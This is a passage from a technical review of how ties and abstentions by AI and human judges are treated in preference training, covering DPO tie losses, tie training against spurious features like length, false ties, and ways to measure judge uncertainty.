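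The studies also measured closeness differently. Tang and colleagues compared overall ratings, which depend on votes against many opponents, while Lee used only the votes between the two chatbots in question. Lee's filter left 34 pairs in the main analysis, and in the median pair the stronger chatbot won 82 percent of the decisive votes. Such wide gaps make a relationship between closeness and ties easier to detect, and Tang and colleagues found slightly fewer draws where the gap was largest. Draws were about three times as common in Tang's data as in Lee's median pair, so the studies may also have counted different votes.

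Lee's other objection is that discarding ties makes chatbots look easier to separate. Suppose a chatbot wins 60 votes, loses 20 and ties 20. Without the ties, it has 75 percent of the votes, a margin of 0.25 over an even split. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, it has 70 percent, a margin of 0.20. At the 10th percentile of Lee's pairs, the margin was 0.133 without ties, 0.105 with half votes and 0.093 when every tie counted against the same chatbot. The number of votes needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of the margin, so by this calculation counting ties as half votes raises the number needed by about 60 percent.

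This probably overstates the problem, because the calculation treats half votes as if they varied as much as full votes. In the example, the chatbot leads by 40 votes with or without the ties, and the ties add no noise to that lead. Someone who discards ties needs the same number of decisive votes as before and only has to replace the ties, which takes 25 percent more votes if a fifth of votes are ties. Discarding ties is therefore reasonable for deciding which chatbot is better, but it exaggerates how often users would notice the difference.

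### Which pairs remain

Discarding ties would do little harm if they occurred at random. But a judge is more likely to name a winner when the difference between the responses is easy to see or when the judge is biased towards one of them, so these pairs make up a larger share of the remaining data.

The Rao-Kupper model can show how large this effect might be. Suppose a judge ties on half of equally good pairs when the responses are the same length (θ = 3), and its bias towards length adds 2 points on the reward scale to a clearly longer response. It compares 2,000 equally good pairs, and in half of them one response is clearly longer. The 1,000 pairs of equal length produce 500 ties and 500 wins. The other 1,000 produce about 246 ties, 711 wins for the longer response and 43 for the shorter one.

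After the developer discards the ties, pairs with a clear length difference make up 60 percent of the data, up from 50 percent. The longer response wins 94 percent of these pairs, compared with 88 percent if the same judge had to choose a winner every time. Discarding ties has strengthened the judge's existing bias toward longer responses, even though the responses in each pair were equally good. Under Davidson's model, the longer response would still win 88 percent of the remaining pairs with a clear length difference, but those pairs would be overrepresented, at 55 percent of the data.

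Developers can counter a bias they know about by discarding the pairs it is likely to affect. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a judge that must always pick a winner, so a tie occurs only when its choice changes after the two responses swap positions. Discarding those ties removes many verdicts that position bias decided. It does nothing about a bias towards length, because the judge can prefer the longer response in both orders. To counter length bias, the LLM-jp-4 pipeline drops pairs in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

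Discarding ties can also change the mix of tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that tied groups are much more common on some tasks than on others, and describes a method called MT-GRPO that corrects for this by preserving the intended proportions of tasks. Without a correction, a developer who wanted equal amounts of coding and creative writing could end up training mostly on whichever one produces fewer ties.

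A model trained without ties also doesn't learn to recognize them. Chen and colleagues found that DPO trained on clear pairs alone gave most new near-equal pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. With β at 0.1, the Rao-Kupper rule applied to the model's margins correctly identified 87 percent of clear pairs but only 33 percent of near-equal ones. This matters less if the developer only wants better translations, and the same model produced the best ones. But if the developer later uses the margins as rewards or to filter new data, those margins will indicate strong preferences between nearly equal responses.

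### Recovering signal from tied groups

In group-based reinforcement learning, a group in which every response gets the same score automatically contributes no training signal. For rewards of +1 and −1, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves more generally that, without a penalty for distance from the reference model, the size of a group's training signal is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. This limit is highest when half the responses succeed, and it shrinks to zero as the rewards approach a tie.

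The argument for avoiding such groups is therefore mainly about cost. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of a tied group as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where p is the chance that the model solves the problem and G is the number of responses. With eight responses, the probability is 0.8 percent at p = 0.5, but 43 percent at p = 0.9 and 66 percent at p = 0.95. A model that improves on a fixed set of problems will eventually spend most of its computation on tied groups.

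*Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates all the responses, drops the tied groups and samples new prompts to fill the batch. GRESO uses results from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will tie and skips them before generating responses. This saves compute that DAPO uses on tied groups, but a wrong prediction can make GRESO skip a useful prompt, a mistake DAPO never makes.

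Other researchers try to learn from tied groups. *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, uses rubric scores for individual steps when all attempts succeed or all fail. For example, two agents may both fail to book a flight, although one found the right flight and the other never opened the website. RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* summarizes, instead uses the entropy of each token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

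In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested whether a model can learn from questions it already answers correctly every time. They sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and kept the questions it answered correctly all eight times. They ranked the answers to each question either by having the model compare them in pairs or by favouring those with low average entropy. They trained the model with DPO and with σ-RRHF, a ranking method that makes higher-ranked answers more likely than lower-ranked ones and also trains the model to imitate the best one.

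On long sums of additions and subtractions, the untrained model solved 10.6 percent of test problems on the first attempt. Imitating correct answers without ranking them raised this to 19.4 percent. σ-RRHF reached 21.2 percent when answers were ranked by the model's own judgments and 29.3 percent when they were ranked by entropy. The gains over imitation show that the model could learn from groups that a right-or-wrong reward treats as ties.

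The results were less consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Ranking of the correct answers | DPO | σ-RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, Qwen3-30B | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Low entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| The model's own judgments | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |

The untrained model solved 67.8 percent. With σ-RRHF, its own judgments gave worse results than random rankings, and they correlated slightly negatively (−0.2) with the larger model's judgments. Breaking ties with a weak judge can therefore do more damage than discarding them. But with the larger model as judge, discarding the same groups would have given up a gain of almost 8 points.

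Random rankings did almost no harm under DPO. This fits the formula from Chen and colleagues, in which the ideal policy is the same as the starting policy when both answers are equally likely to win. Random rankings lowered accuracy by about 3 points under σ-RRHF, which has no reference model to keep the policy close to its starting point.

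## The case for training on ties as evidence of equal quality

If two responses really are equally good, a tie between them is information the policy could learn from, and discarding the tie loses it. For example, the two explanations of why ice floats are both correct and differ only in wording. A policy that comes to strongly favour one wording has learned something false about quality, and a label marking the two as equal could correct it. Ordinary DPO has no label for equal quality, so a developer has to change the loss or express the tie as wins.

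### How a tie becomes a training target

Chen and colleagues kept DPO's definition of a reward but replaced the Bradley-Terry probability in the loss with either the Rao-Kupper version, which gives DPO-RK, or the Davidson version, which gives DPO-D.

When A wins, the DPO-RK loss is the ordinary one with the indifference threshold α subtracted from the reward margin d:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{win}} = -\log \sigma(d - \alpha)$$

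For a tie, the Rao-Kupper probability equals the chance that A wins times the chance that B wins, multiplied by the constant θ² − 1, where θ = e^α. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log \sigma(d - \alpha) - \log \sigma(-d - \alpha) - \log(\theta^2 - 1)$$

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The other two are the losses for a win by A and a win by B. So training on a tie in DPO-RK is the same as training on the pair twice, once with each response as the winner.

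The slope of each loss gives the force with which a record widens the margin:

$$\text{win: } \sigma(\alpha - d) \qquad\qquad \text{tie: } \sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(\alpha + d)$$

The force of a win is always positive, so a win moves the margin in the winner's favour. The force of a tie is zero when the rewards are equal, negative when A is ahead and positive when B is ahead, so a tie pushes the margin back towards zero.

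DPO-D works in nearly the same way. Davidson's tie probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the square root into a factor of one half, so a tie in DPO-D counts as half a win for each response. The table compares the forces at the settings Chen and colleagues used, θ = 3 and ν = 1. The last row shows ordinary DPO when the developer labels each tied pair both ways, with each label at half weight.

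| Loss and verdict | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, win | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DPO-RK, win | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| DPO-D, win | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| DPO-RK, tie | 0 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| DPO-D, tie | 0 | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary DPO, tie with both labels | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |

A tie has no effect when the margin is zero, whereas an arbitrary winner would still push the policy. Once the policy favours one of the two responses, the tie pushes harder as the margin grows. Wins are also stronger under the new losses. At a margin of 1, a win in DPO-RK pushes almost twice as hard as one in ordinary DPO, because the margin has not cleared the threshold of 1.10.

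All these losses depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If both responses become much less likely by the same factor, the margin stays at zero and the tie loss doesn't change. The losses therefore treat a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two terrible ones.

### Results in translation, summarization and mathematics

The translation and summarization experiments used the same mix of clear and near-equal pairs that had made ordinary DPO worse. With the near-equal pairs labelled as ties, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. At any given distance from the reference model, they performed better than ordinary DPO. Discarding ties and raising β can also keep the policy close, but loses more performance.

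The trained models also identified new ties. DPO-RK correctly labeled 72 percent of near-equal translation pairs as ties, compared with 33 percent for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, but it was less accurate on clear pairs, at 74 percent against 87. On new near-equal pairs, the average margin was close to zero for every method, but for ordinary DPO on clear pairs this was because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. Its margins had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for DPO-RK.

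These experiments showed that training on ties could bring some stability and do no harm. The version that Chen and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 also reports better task performance than ordinary DPO. It includes a second test, on Chinese-to-English translation, with preference data from the ALMA-R project. In this test, they counted two translations as tied if different automatic metrics ranked them differently. Both new methods beat ordinary DPO on every metric, with each method at its best value of β.

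This definition of a tie is odd, because disagreement between two metrics doesn't mean the translations are equally good. One metric may reward fluency and the other literal accuracy. Pushing the margin towards zero might still help, since it stops the policy from learning the quirks of whichever metric supplied the label. If so, the gain comes from treating disagreement cautiously, and it is weak evidence that the translations in each pair were equal in quality.

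The mathematical test uses a much firmer definition of a tie. For each GSM8K problem, the researchers sampled eight solutions, and if all eight were correct, they took two at random as a tie. No judge was involved, so the two solutions were certain to be equal in correctness, the only quality the test measured. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 70.9 percent of the test problems. DPO-RK and DPO-D did better than ordinary DPO, and Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to "higher preservation of correctness". Clear pairs come only from problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, and training on those pairs alone can damage its performance on problems it already solves. The ties come from the problems it already solves, and they probably limit the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point on those problems.

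Small gains on GSM8K may be due to chance. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so at about 71 percent accuracy the standard error from the choice of problems alone is 1.2 points. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K and repeated some training runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation between runs reached 2.01 points for models with 3 billion parameters, the size of the model in Chen's test.

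A milder way to respect ties between correct answers is to leave them uncompared. GraphDPO, the method in *Beyond Pairs* (2026), compares every correct solution with every incorrect one but makes no comparisons within either group. On GSM8K it beat two methods that force all the solutions into a strict order, which scored 88.82 and 89.65 percent. That supports the case against ranking tied answers, but GraphDPO doesn't push correct solutions towards equality, so the policy can still prefer one of them.

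A model can benefit from learning to prefer one correct answer over another. Hiss and colleagues had a larger model rank a small model's correct answers, and DPO on those rankings raised the small model's GSM8K accuracy by almost 8 points. Two solutions can reach the same number even though one is clearer or sounder, and a loss that trains the model to score them equally would remove the signal that produced this gain.

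### Equal scores from an AI judge

Equal scores from an AI judge are weaker evidence of equal quality than eight correct answers. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained on such ties in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization). Their loss is the same as in DPO-RK, but with a lower threshold of 0.5, at which a judge would tie on 24 percent of equally good pairs.

The pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Two responses tied if their weighted total scores were the same. In one such pair, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave each 8.5. A widely used version of the dataset still marks one as better, so ordinary DPO training on it teaches the policy a preference that GPT-4's scores don't support.

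Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent were ties, and trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on them with TODO and with ordinary DPO. They measured how often each model preferred the right response, both in 1,500 new pairs with a clear winner and on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The models trained with TODO were consistently more accurate, and they also did better on MT-Bench and several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

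Part of this advantage does not come from ties, because TODO beat ordinary DPO even on data without them. On that data, the methods differ only in that TODO requires a win to clear the threshold. Guo and colleagues suggest that the threshold makes training less sensitive to noisy labels. The training sets were all the same size, so the one with 30 percent ties had only 14,000 clear pairs. The best test of whether the ties add information would be to train TODO on those 14,000 pairs, with and without the 6,000 ties.

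It also matters how many of the equal scores are correct. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, one response was better according to the reference labels in about 87 percent of the pairs that tied when the responses were scored separately. GPT-5 used few distinct scores. UltraFeedback's weighted totals may be finer, but they can give the same number to a more truthful answer and a more helpful one. Training on such a tie as equal quality teaches the policy to treat truthfulness and helpfulness as interchangeable at the rate the weights imply.

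### Ties in reward models

Developers who train a separate reward model can use the same tie loss, because it needs only a reward for each response. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2024. They used open-weight language models to label ties in an existing dataset of human comparisons, and training on these labels with the Rao-Kupper loss worked better than training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

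They also wanted to repair older datasets in which human labellers had no tie option. Their repair uses an exact formula for how far the estimated gap, Δr̂, shrinks below the true gap, Δr, if labellers flip a coin on pairs they would have called ties:

$$\Delta \hat{r} = \Delta r + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta r}}$$

When the true gap is positive, the logarithm is negative, and at θ = 3 it can shrink the estimate by up to 0.51. True and estimated gaps correspond one to one, so the developer can reverse the formula during training to recover the true gap.

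The correction assumes that labellers choose at random between tied responses. If they instead pick the one that seems slightly better, the estimate needs no correction, and applying it would turn a true gap of 1 into 1.29. Landesberg's results are evidence against random choice, at least for ties that come from separate scores, because GPT-5 usually picked the right winner when it compared those pairs directly.

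Labels can also be graded. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, by Liu, Pan and colleagues, generalizes the usual win-or-lose label to any number of grades, including ties and verdicts such as "slightly better". Its central condition is that the labels must be right on average. If a group of labellers would prefer response A 70 percent of the time, the average label for that pair should be 0.7. Some of the labels can be ties, which count as 0.5, as long as the others bring the average to 0.7. If a single AI judge supplies all the labels and calls the pair a tie every time, the average is 0.5, which violates the condition.

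A recent reward model for video suggests that large gaps in quality can cause as much trouble as small ones. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained the model using the Bradley-Terry model with ties. Their data mixed about 30,000 pairs of videos from the same generator, which were often close in quality, with easier pairs, such as real videos against generated ones. The loss kept widening the margins on the easy pairs. The reward model learned superficial signs that a video was artificial and became less sensitive to the fine differences in close pairs.

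To fix this, they capped the margin on easy pairs at the recent average margin on close ones, so an easy pair stops contributing to training once it reaches the cap. The final model beat earlier reward models by 11.0 and 14.7 percent in accuracy. However, its main training formula contains terms only for wins, and the researchers also changed the architecture and the data. The result is evidence that developers now use the tie model, but only weak evidence that ties improve a reward model.

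### Smaller judges that may declare a tie

If ties carry information, a judge that can declare them may be more useful than a more capable judge that must always choose. *When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that small models that could declare ties gave better alignment than large language models or human experts forced to choose. The paper concludes that respecting the limit of what a labeller can tell apart matters more than making the labeller more capable.

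The Rao-Kupper model shows how this could happen. In the earlier example with a quality gap of 1, a tie option raised the accuracy of the judge's decisive verdicts from 73 to 81 percent, though it also reduced their number. A judge forced to choose would need perceptual errors about a third smaller to reach the same accuracy. Davidson's model predicts no such gain, so the advantage depends on the small judges tying on the pairs they would otherwise get wrong.

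The main comparison changes both the size of the judge and whether it can declare a tie. A large judge with a tie option might do better than either, so the comparison doesn't show that size is unimportant. The training method also sorted ties into "both good" and "both bad", which gave it more information than a plain tie would.

This split addresses the weakness of losses that depend only on the margin. Suppose a policy writes two explanations of why ice floats, and both say that cold things rise. An ordinary tie loss keeps their rewards equal, which is correct but useless, because the developer wants the policy to write neither. If both explanations were right, the developer would want it to write either one. A label that separates the two cases lets training make both responses more likely when they are good and less likely when they are bad. *When Labelers Stay Silent* describes its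 objectives as pushing the policy towards responses with high rewards while limiting unreliable updates.

The split requires the judge to decide whether the responses are good in absolute terms, which a comparison alone doesn't reveal. The categories also have to separate a bad response from one that the judge cannot assess. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators with degrees in science or engineering compared two answers and could see the correct answer. They could choose a tie, meaning that both were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label is convenient for an audit but would be a poor training signal, because the policy should write fewer wrong answers but has no reason to change when nobody could judge the answers.

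### Ties against spurious features

Besides giving information about two responses, ties can teach a policy which features of a response matter. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, distinguish features that determine how good a response is from spurious features, which only correlate with quality in the training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better, but not because they are longer.

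Clear preferences cannot fully separate quality from length. If the better response is usually also the longer one, rewarding length helps to predict the winner, so training puts some weight on it. Thornley and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF do this even with unlimited, correctly labeled data. The policy may then misbehave when the longer response is not the better one.

Their remedy, tie training, has two steps. The developer collects pairs of responses that are equally good, and then trains on them with the ordinary loss, choosing the winner at random or including each pair once with each label. To see why it works, write the reward margin as a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses:

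$$d = w_q\,\Delta q + w_s\,\Delta s$$

Here Δq is the difference in real quality, Δs is the difference in a spurious feature such as length, and w_q and w_s are the policy's learned weights. In a true tie Δq is zero, so any margin must come from the spurious feature. Suppose the longer response is ahead by a margin of 1. A label in its favour gives a gradient of 0.27 towards a wider margin, and a label against it gives a gradient of 0.73 towards a narrower one. The average is a gradient of 0.23 towards a narrower margin, which can only be achieved by reducing w_s. Because Δq is zero, w_q doesn't change.

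The proof that tie training reduces spurious weights requires several conditions:

- The policy's preferences must be a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and training may change only the weights.
- The weights must stay fairly close to their starting values, and a further technical condition on stability must hold.
- At least some of the tied pairs must differ in the spurious feature.

Training on ties reduces a policy's reliance on spurious features, and the reduction grows with the share of ties in the data. Near-ties work almost as well as exact ties, but the data must still include some clear preferences, because a policy trained only on ties could not learn to prefer better responses. The developer doesn't need to know what the spurious features are, as long as the tied responses differ in them.

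In linear models, which meet the first condition exactly, training on ties cut the spurious weights to a third of their size. The researchers also tested a neural network on data in which they had reversed the correlation between quality and the spurious features. When the network trained only on clear preferences, its accuracy stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to around 70 percent by 32,000 pairs.

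In the test closest to real preference training, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also gave irrelevant facts, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value in the training data. Thornley and colleagues added 30 percent near-ties with random labels. The tied hotels differed greatly in the irrelevant facts in one version and only a little in the other.

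| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant facts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant facts | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties saw more data, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement. Both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, and the kind with large irrelevant differences helped much more when the correlation was reversed. The second model also did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, so those two tests may not be equally hard.

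These results seem to contradict the experiments in which near-equal pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation, but the two tasks have different criteria for success. The hotel test measures only which of two options the model prefers, so smaller margins don't matter as long as they keep the correct sign. A translation model has to write better sentences than before, which requires moving away from the reference model, and the near-equal pairs limited that movement. The translation experiments also didn't test cases where appearance was a poor guide to quality, which is where tie training is supposed to help.

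A developer could instead ask the judge to examine each near-tie more closely and name the slightly better response. Thornley and colleagues argue that this is risky, because spurious features have the most influence on close decisions. A judge that slightly favors length would pick the longer response in most near-ties, and the new labels would strengthen the bias the developer wanted to remove. The developer could also build pairs in which the better response is shorter. Such pairs correct a bias more efficiently than ties do, but only for features that the developer can name and measure.

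In the hotel experiment, the researchers set the true value of every hotel themselves, so they knew which pairs were equal. Most training runs lack this advantage, and training on ties doesn't help a developer find equal pairs. If a certain kind of appearance misleads the best available judge, that judge's ties cannot teach the policy to ignore it.

### When the tie is false

Suppose a policy writes two proofs of the same theorem. One is correct, and the other divides by a quantity that could be zero. The judge follows both arguments but misses the error and calls a tie. Δs may be close to zero because the proofs look alike, but Δq is large. Training on the tie still pushes the margin towards zero, which removes the preference for correct answers in the same way that it removed the preference for long ones. It does this mainly by reducing the weight on whatever feature of the policy's internal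 computation distinguishes a valid step from an invalid one.

A few false ties would do little damage if the judge usually spotted such errors. Suppose it spots the error in half of the pairs, naming the valid proof as the winner, and declares the other half ties. Under DPO-RK with θ = 3, the margin in favour of the valid proof settles at 1.27, where the effects of the wins and ties on the margin balance. If the judge spots only one error in five, the margin settles at 0.44, and if it spots none, the margin settles at zero.

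If a developer discards the ties in this example, only correct verdicts remain, and the margin keeps growing as training continues. Even the judge that spots one error in five moves the margin in the right direction, though more slowly. Forcing the judge to choose would be no better than training on the false ties, because random guesses between the two proofs also push the margin towards zero on average. The tie option keeps the judge from inventing winners, but on pairs like these it protects the policy only if the developer leaves the ties out of training.

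Sorting the ties could make matters worse. A judge that misses the error would probably label the pair "both good", and training would then make the flawed proof more likely, whereas a plain tie loss would only have kept it as likely as the correct one. Training would thus reward the policy for flawed proofs whose errors are hard to see.

The GSM8K and hotel ties avoid this problem because their equality doesn't depend on a judge's ability to notice differences. An automatic checker confirmed the GSM8K answers, and the researchers set the hotel values themselves. A developer can construct similar ties for other features, for example by changing only the formatting of a response. But these ties are guaranteed to be equal only in what the developer controls or checks. A GSM8K solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out would tie with a sound one, and the loss would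 treat the faulty reasoning as equally good.

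## The case for treating ties and abstentions as uncertainty

A judge that calls two proofs a tie may have followed both and found no difference, or it may have lost track of the argument halfway through. A developer who discards every tie, or trains on every tie as if the proofs were equally good, treats both cases the same way. If the developer instead reads a tie or an abstention mainly as evidence that the judge is unsure, they should measure that doubt and adjust the training accordingly. The same applies to decisive verdicts, because a judge that must pick a winner can be as unsure as one that calls a tie.

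### What a judge can be unsure about

A better judge could pick the winner between a valid proof and an invalid one, but would not help when the criterion does not settle which response is better. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two correct answers to the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, one that is just "5050" and one that shows the formula. The judge in this example picks whichever answer comes second, citing the formula's detail in one order and the bare number's concision in the other. The instruction asks for the better response without ranking detail against brevity, so both reasons are acceptable and position decides the winner. To fix this, the instruction needs to be more specific about which quality matters more.

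Human labels can have the same problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of variation in human ratings: people interpret the task differently, they make mistakes, and they have to pick one option when several seem reasonable. Suppose 100 people must choose between the two answers and split evenly. Half may want brevity and half detail, or all 100 may find either answer reasonable and pick at random, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

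Guerdan and colleagues tell these cases apart by asking raters for every option they consider reasonable. In the first case, 50 people would name only the short answer and 50 only the long one, while in the second all 100 would name both. A tie option can also tell the cases apart if the instructions reserve it for pairs where either choice is reasonable. A rater who cannot follow the proofs then needs a separate way to say so.

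### The probabilities behind a verdict

The measure of doubt that takes the least computation is the probability that the judge assigns to each possible answer. Wang and colleagues compared eight ways to turn a judge's score probabilities into a preference. Taking the most likely score produced the most ties and, in three of four tests, the lowest accuracy. On the benchmark RewardBench, its accuracy was 84.0 percent with GPT-4o and 72.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, while the probability-weighted average reached 88.0 and 79.3 percent. Most of the difference came from ties, which counted as half right.

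A finer scale does not always reduce ties. Moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale cut GPT-4o's tie rate from 16 to 3 percent when its average score was rounded, but raised it from 17 to 20 percent when its most likely score was used. The judge probably concentrates its scores on a few numbers, however many are available.

When two responses tie on the judge's most likely score, the one with the higher average score is still better about 70 percent of the time. Even so, squared error suggests that turning these ties into wins would make the labels worse. A label of 1 for the response with the higher average score has an average squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a label of 0.5 and 0.21 for a label of 0.7.

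Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring can hide its uncertainty. Once it has written an argument for a score, its final probabilities mostly reflect that argument. With an explanation, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy using the average score fell from 79.3 to 72.7 percent.

Raw probabilities also tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared GPT-4-turbo's confidence with how often it agreed with human annotators on chat responses, and found an average gap of about 22 percentage points. Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number worked no better. Between a right verdict and a wrong one, the right one had the higher stated confidence 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

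### Repeated calls

Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, but a developer can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median rate across pairs was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but for each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had a rate above 20 percent. The highest rate was 56 percent; it could exceed 50 percent only because the judges could also call a tie.

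These figures probably overstate how unstable judges are on ordinary data. Yagubyan chose close pairs, whose responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and tested only two small models from one company. The response order also varied randomly between calls, so some of the changes come from position bias.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero reduced the rates to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. This makes the labels more reproducible but hides the judge's uncertainty. At temperature zero, a judge will pick A almost every time whether it gives A a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent.

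The majority of 11 calls to the judge matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90 percent took 15 calls, and even 50 did not reach 95 percent. To measure doubt, a developer needs the share of calls favoring each response more than the majority, and 11 calls estimate that share poorly. If the true share is 60 percent, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so it is hard to tell the judge from one that is evenly split.

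The 50-call majority is also only the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests, which repeating one wording would not have revealed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends reporting how strongly a judge's repeated verdicts correlate, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that all the calls share.

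### Swapping the order

Asking a judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, can reveal doubt that repeating the same call misses. The final version of *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations across 22 tasks. Judges' reversals when the order was swapped were not due to chance, and depended strongly on the quality gap between the responses but only weakly on the length of the prompt. The wider the gap, the more often the judge picked the same response in both orders.

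This fits the view that position bias adds a fixed bonus, so the verdict reverses only when the judge perceives a small gap between the proofs. The actual gap may still be large, because position also decides the verdict when the judge cannot follow either proof.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) provide evidence that difficulty affects how often judges reverse their verdicts. They measured reversal rates for 16 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and on JudgeBench, a harder set where one response is objectively correct. The median rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7 to 25.3 percent, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths. A rise in reversals could therefore mean that the responses have become closer in quality or that they have become too hard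 for the judge to assess.

When a judge reverses its answer after the order of a pair is swapped, repeated calls can sometimes recover a preference. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested three models on pairs from five datasets, showing each pair 12 times in each order. In 93.7 to 99.3 percent of pairs, the model gave the same answer all 12 times in at least one order. They suggest that this happens when the model's position bias favors the response it prefers.

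Suppose a judge picks A all three times when A comes first, but picks B twice and A once when B comes first. That one vote for A suggests that the judge leans towards A and that position bias produced the two votes for B. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore keep asking the judge in both orders until one response has more votes, and call a tie only if the votes are still level after 12 rounds. This took 81 percent fewer calls on average than always asking 24 times, with similar accuracy. A tie that remains after this procedure is much better evidence that the judge is uncertain than a single reversal when the order is swapped.

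### Soft labels and smaller weights

Once a developer has a probability p that A is better, the simplest use is a soft label, which replaces the usual choice between 0 and 1 with p itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

Here d is the reward margin in favour of A, and p is the label. Training widens the margin in proportion to p − σ(d), which reaches zero when d = ln(p/(1 − p)). Training therefore stops widening the margin at 0.41 for a label of 0.6, and at 2.20 for a label of 0.9.

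Constitutional AI used soft labels in 2022, when Anthropic trained its reward model on the probabilities the judge gave to the two options. When the judge reasoned step by step first, these probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Anthropic limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. With that limit, no single pair can push the margin beyond 0.41 in either direction. There is little direct evidence that soft labels produce better models. Wang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that trained models on judges' probabilities, but neither compared the results with training on plain verdicts.

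The other option is to keep the winner but multiply the loss by a weight, so that doubtful pairs count less. The table compares this method with soft labels, using a weight of 2p − 1, which is 0 when the judge is evenly split and 1 when it is certain. Positive numbers mean that the margin in favour of A widens.

| Probability that A is better | Soft label, margin 0 | Soft label, margin 3 | Weighted win, margin 0 | Weighted win, margin 3 |
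|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Soft labels and weighted wins initially push the policy equally hard toward the favored answer, but only a soft label reduces a margin that is already large. The better choice depends on the source of the doubt. If 60 percent of users want the detailed answer and 40 percent want the short one, a soft label of 0.6 is correct, and the policy should have only a mild preference. But if the judge gives 0.6 because it cannot follow two proofs, one of them may still be clearly better. A soft label would then weaken a correct preference that the policy had learned from other pairs, while a win with a small weight would leave it almost unchanged.

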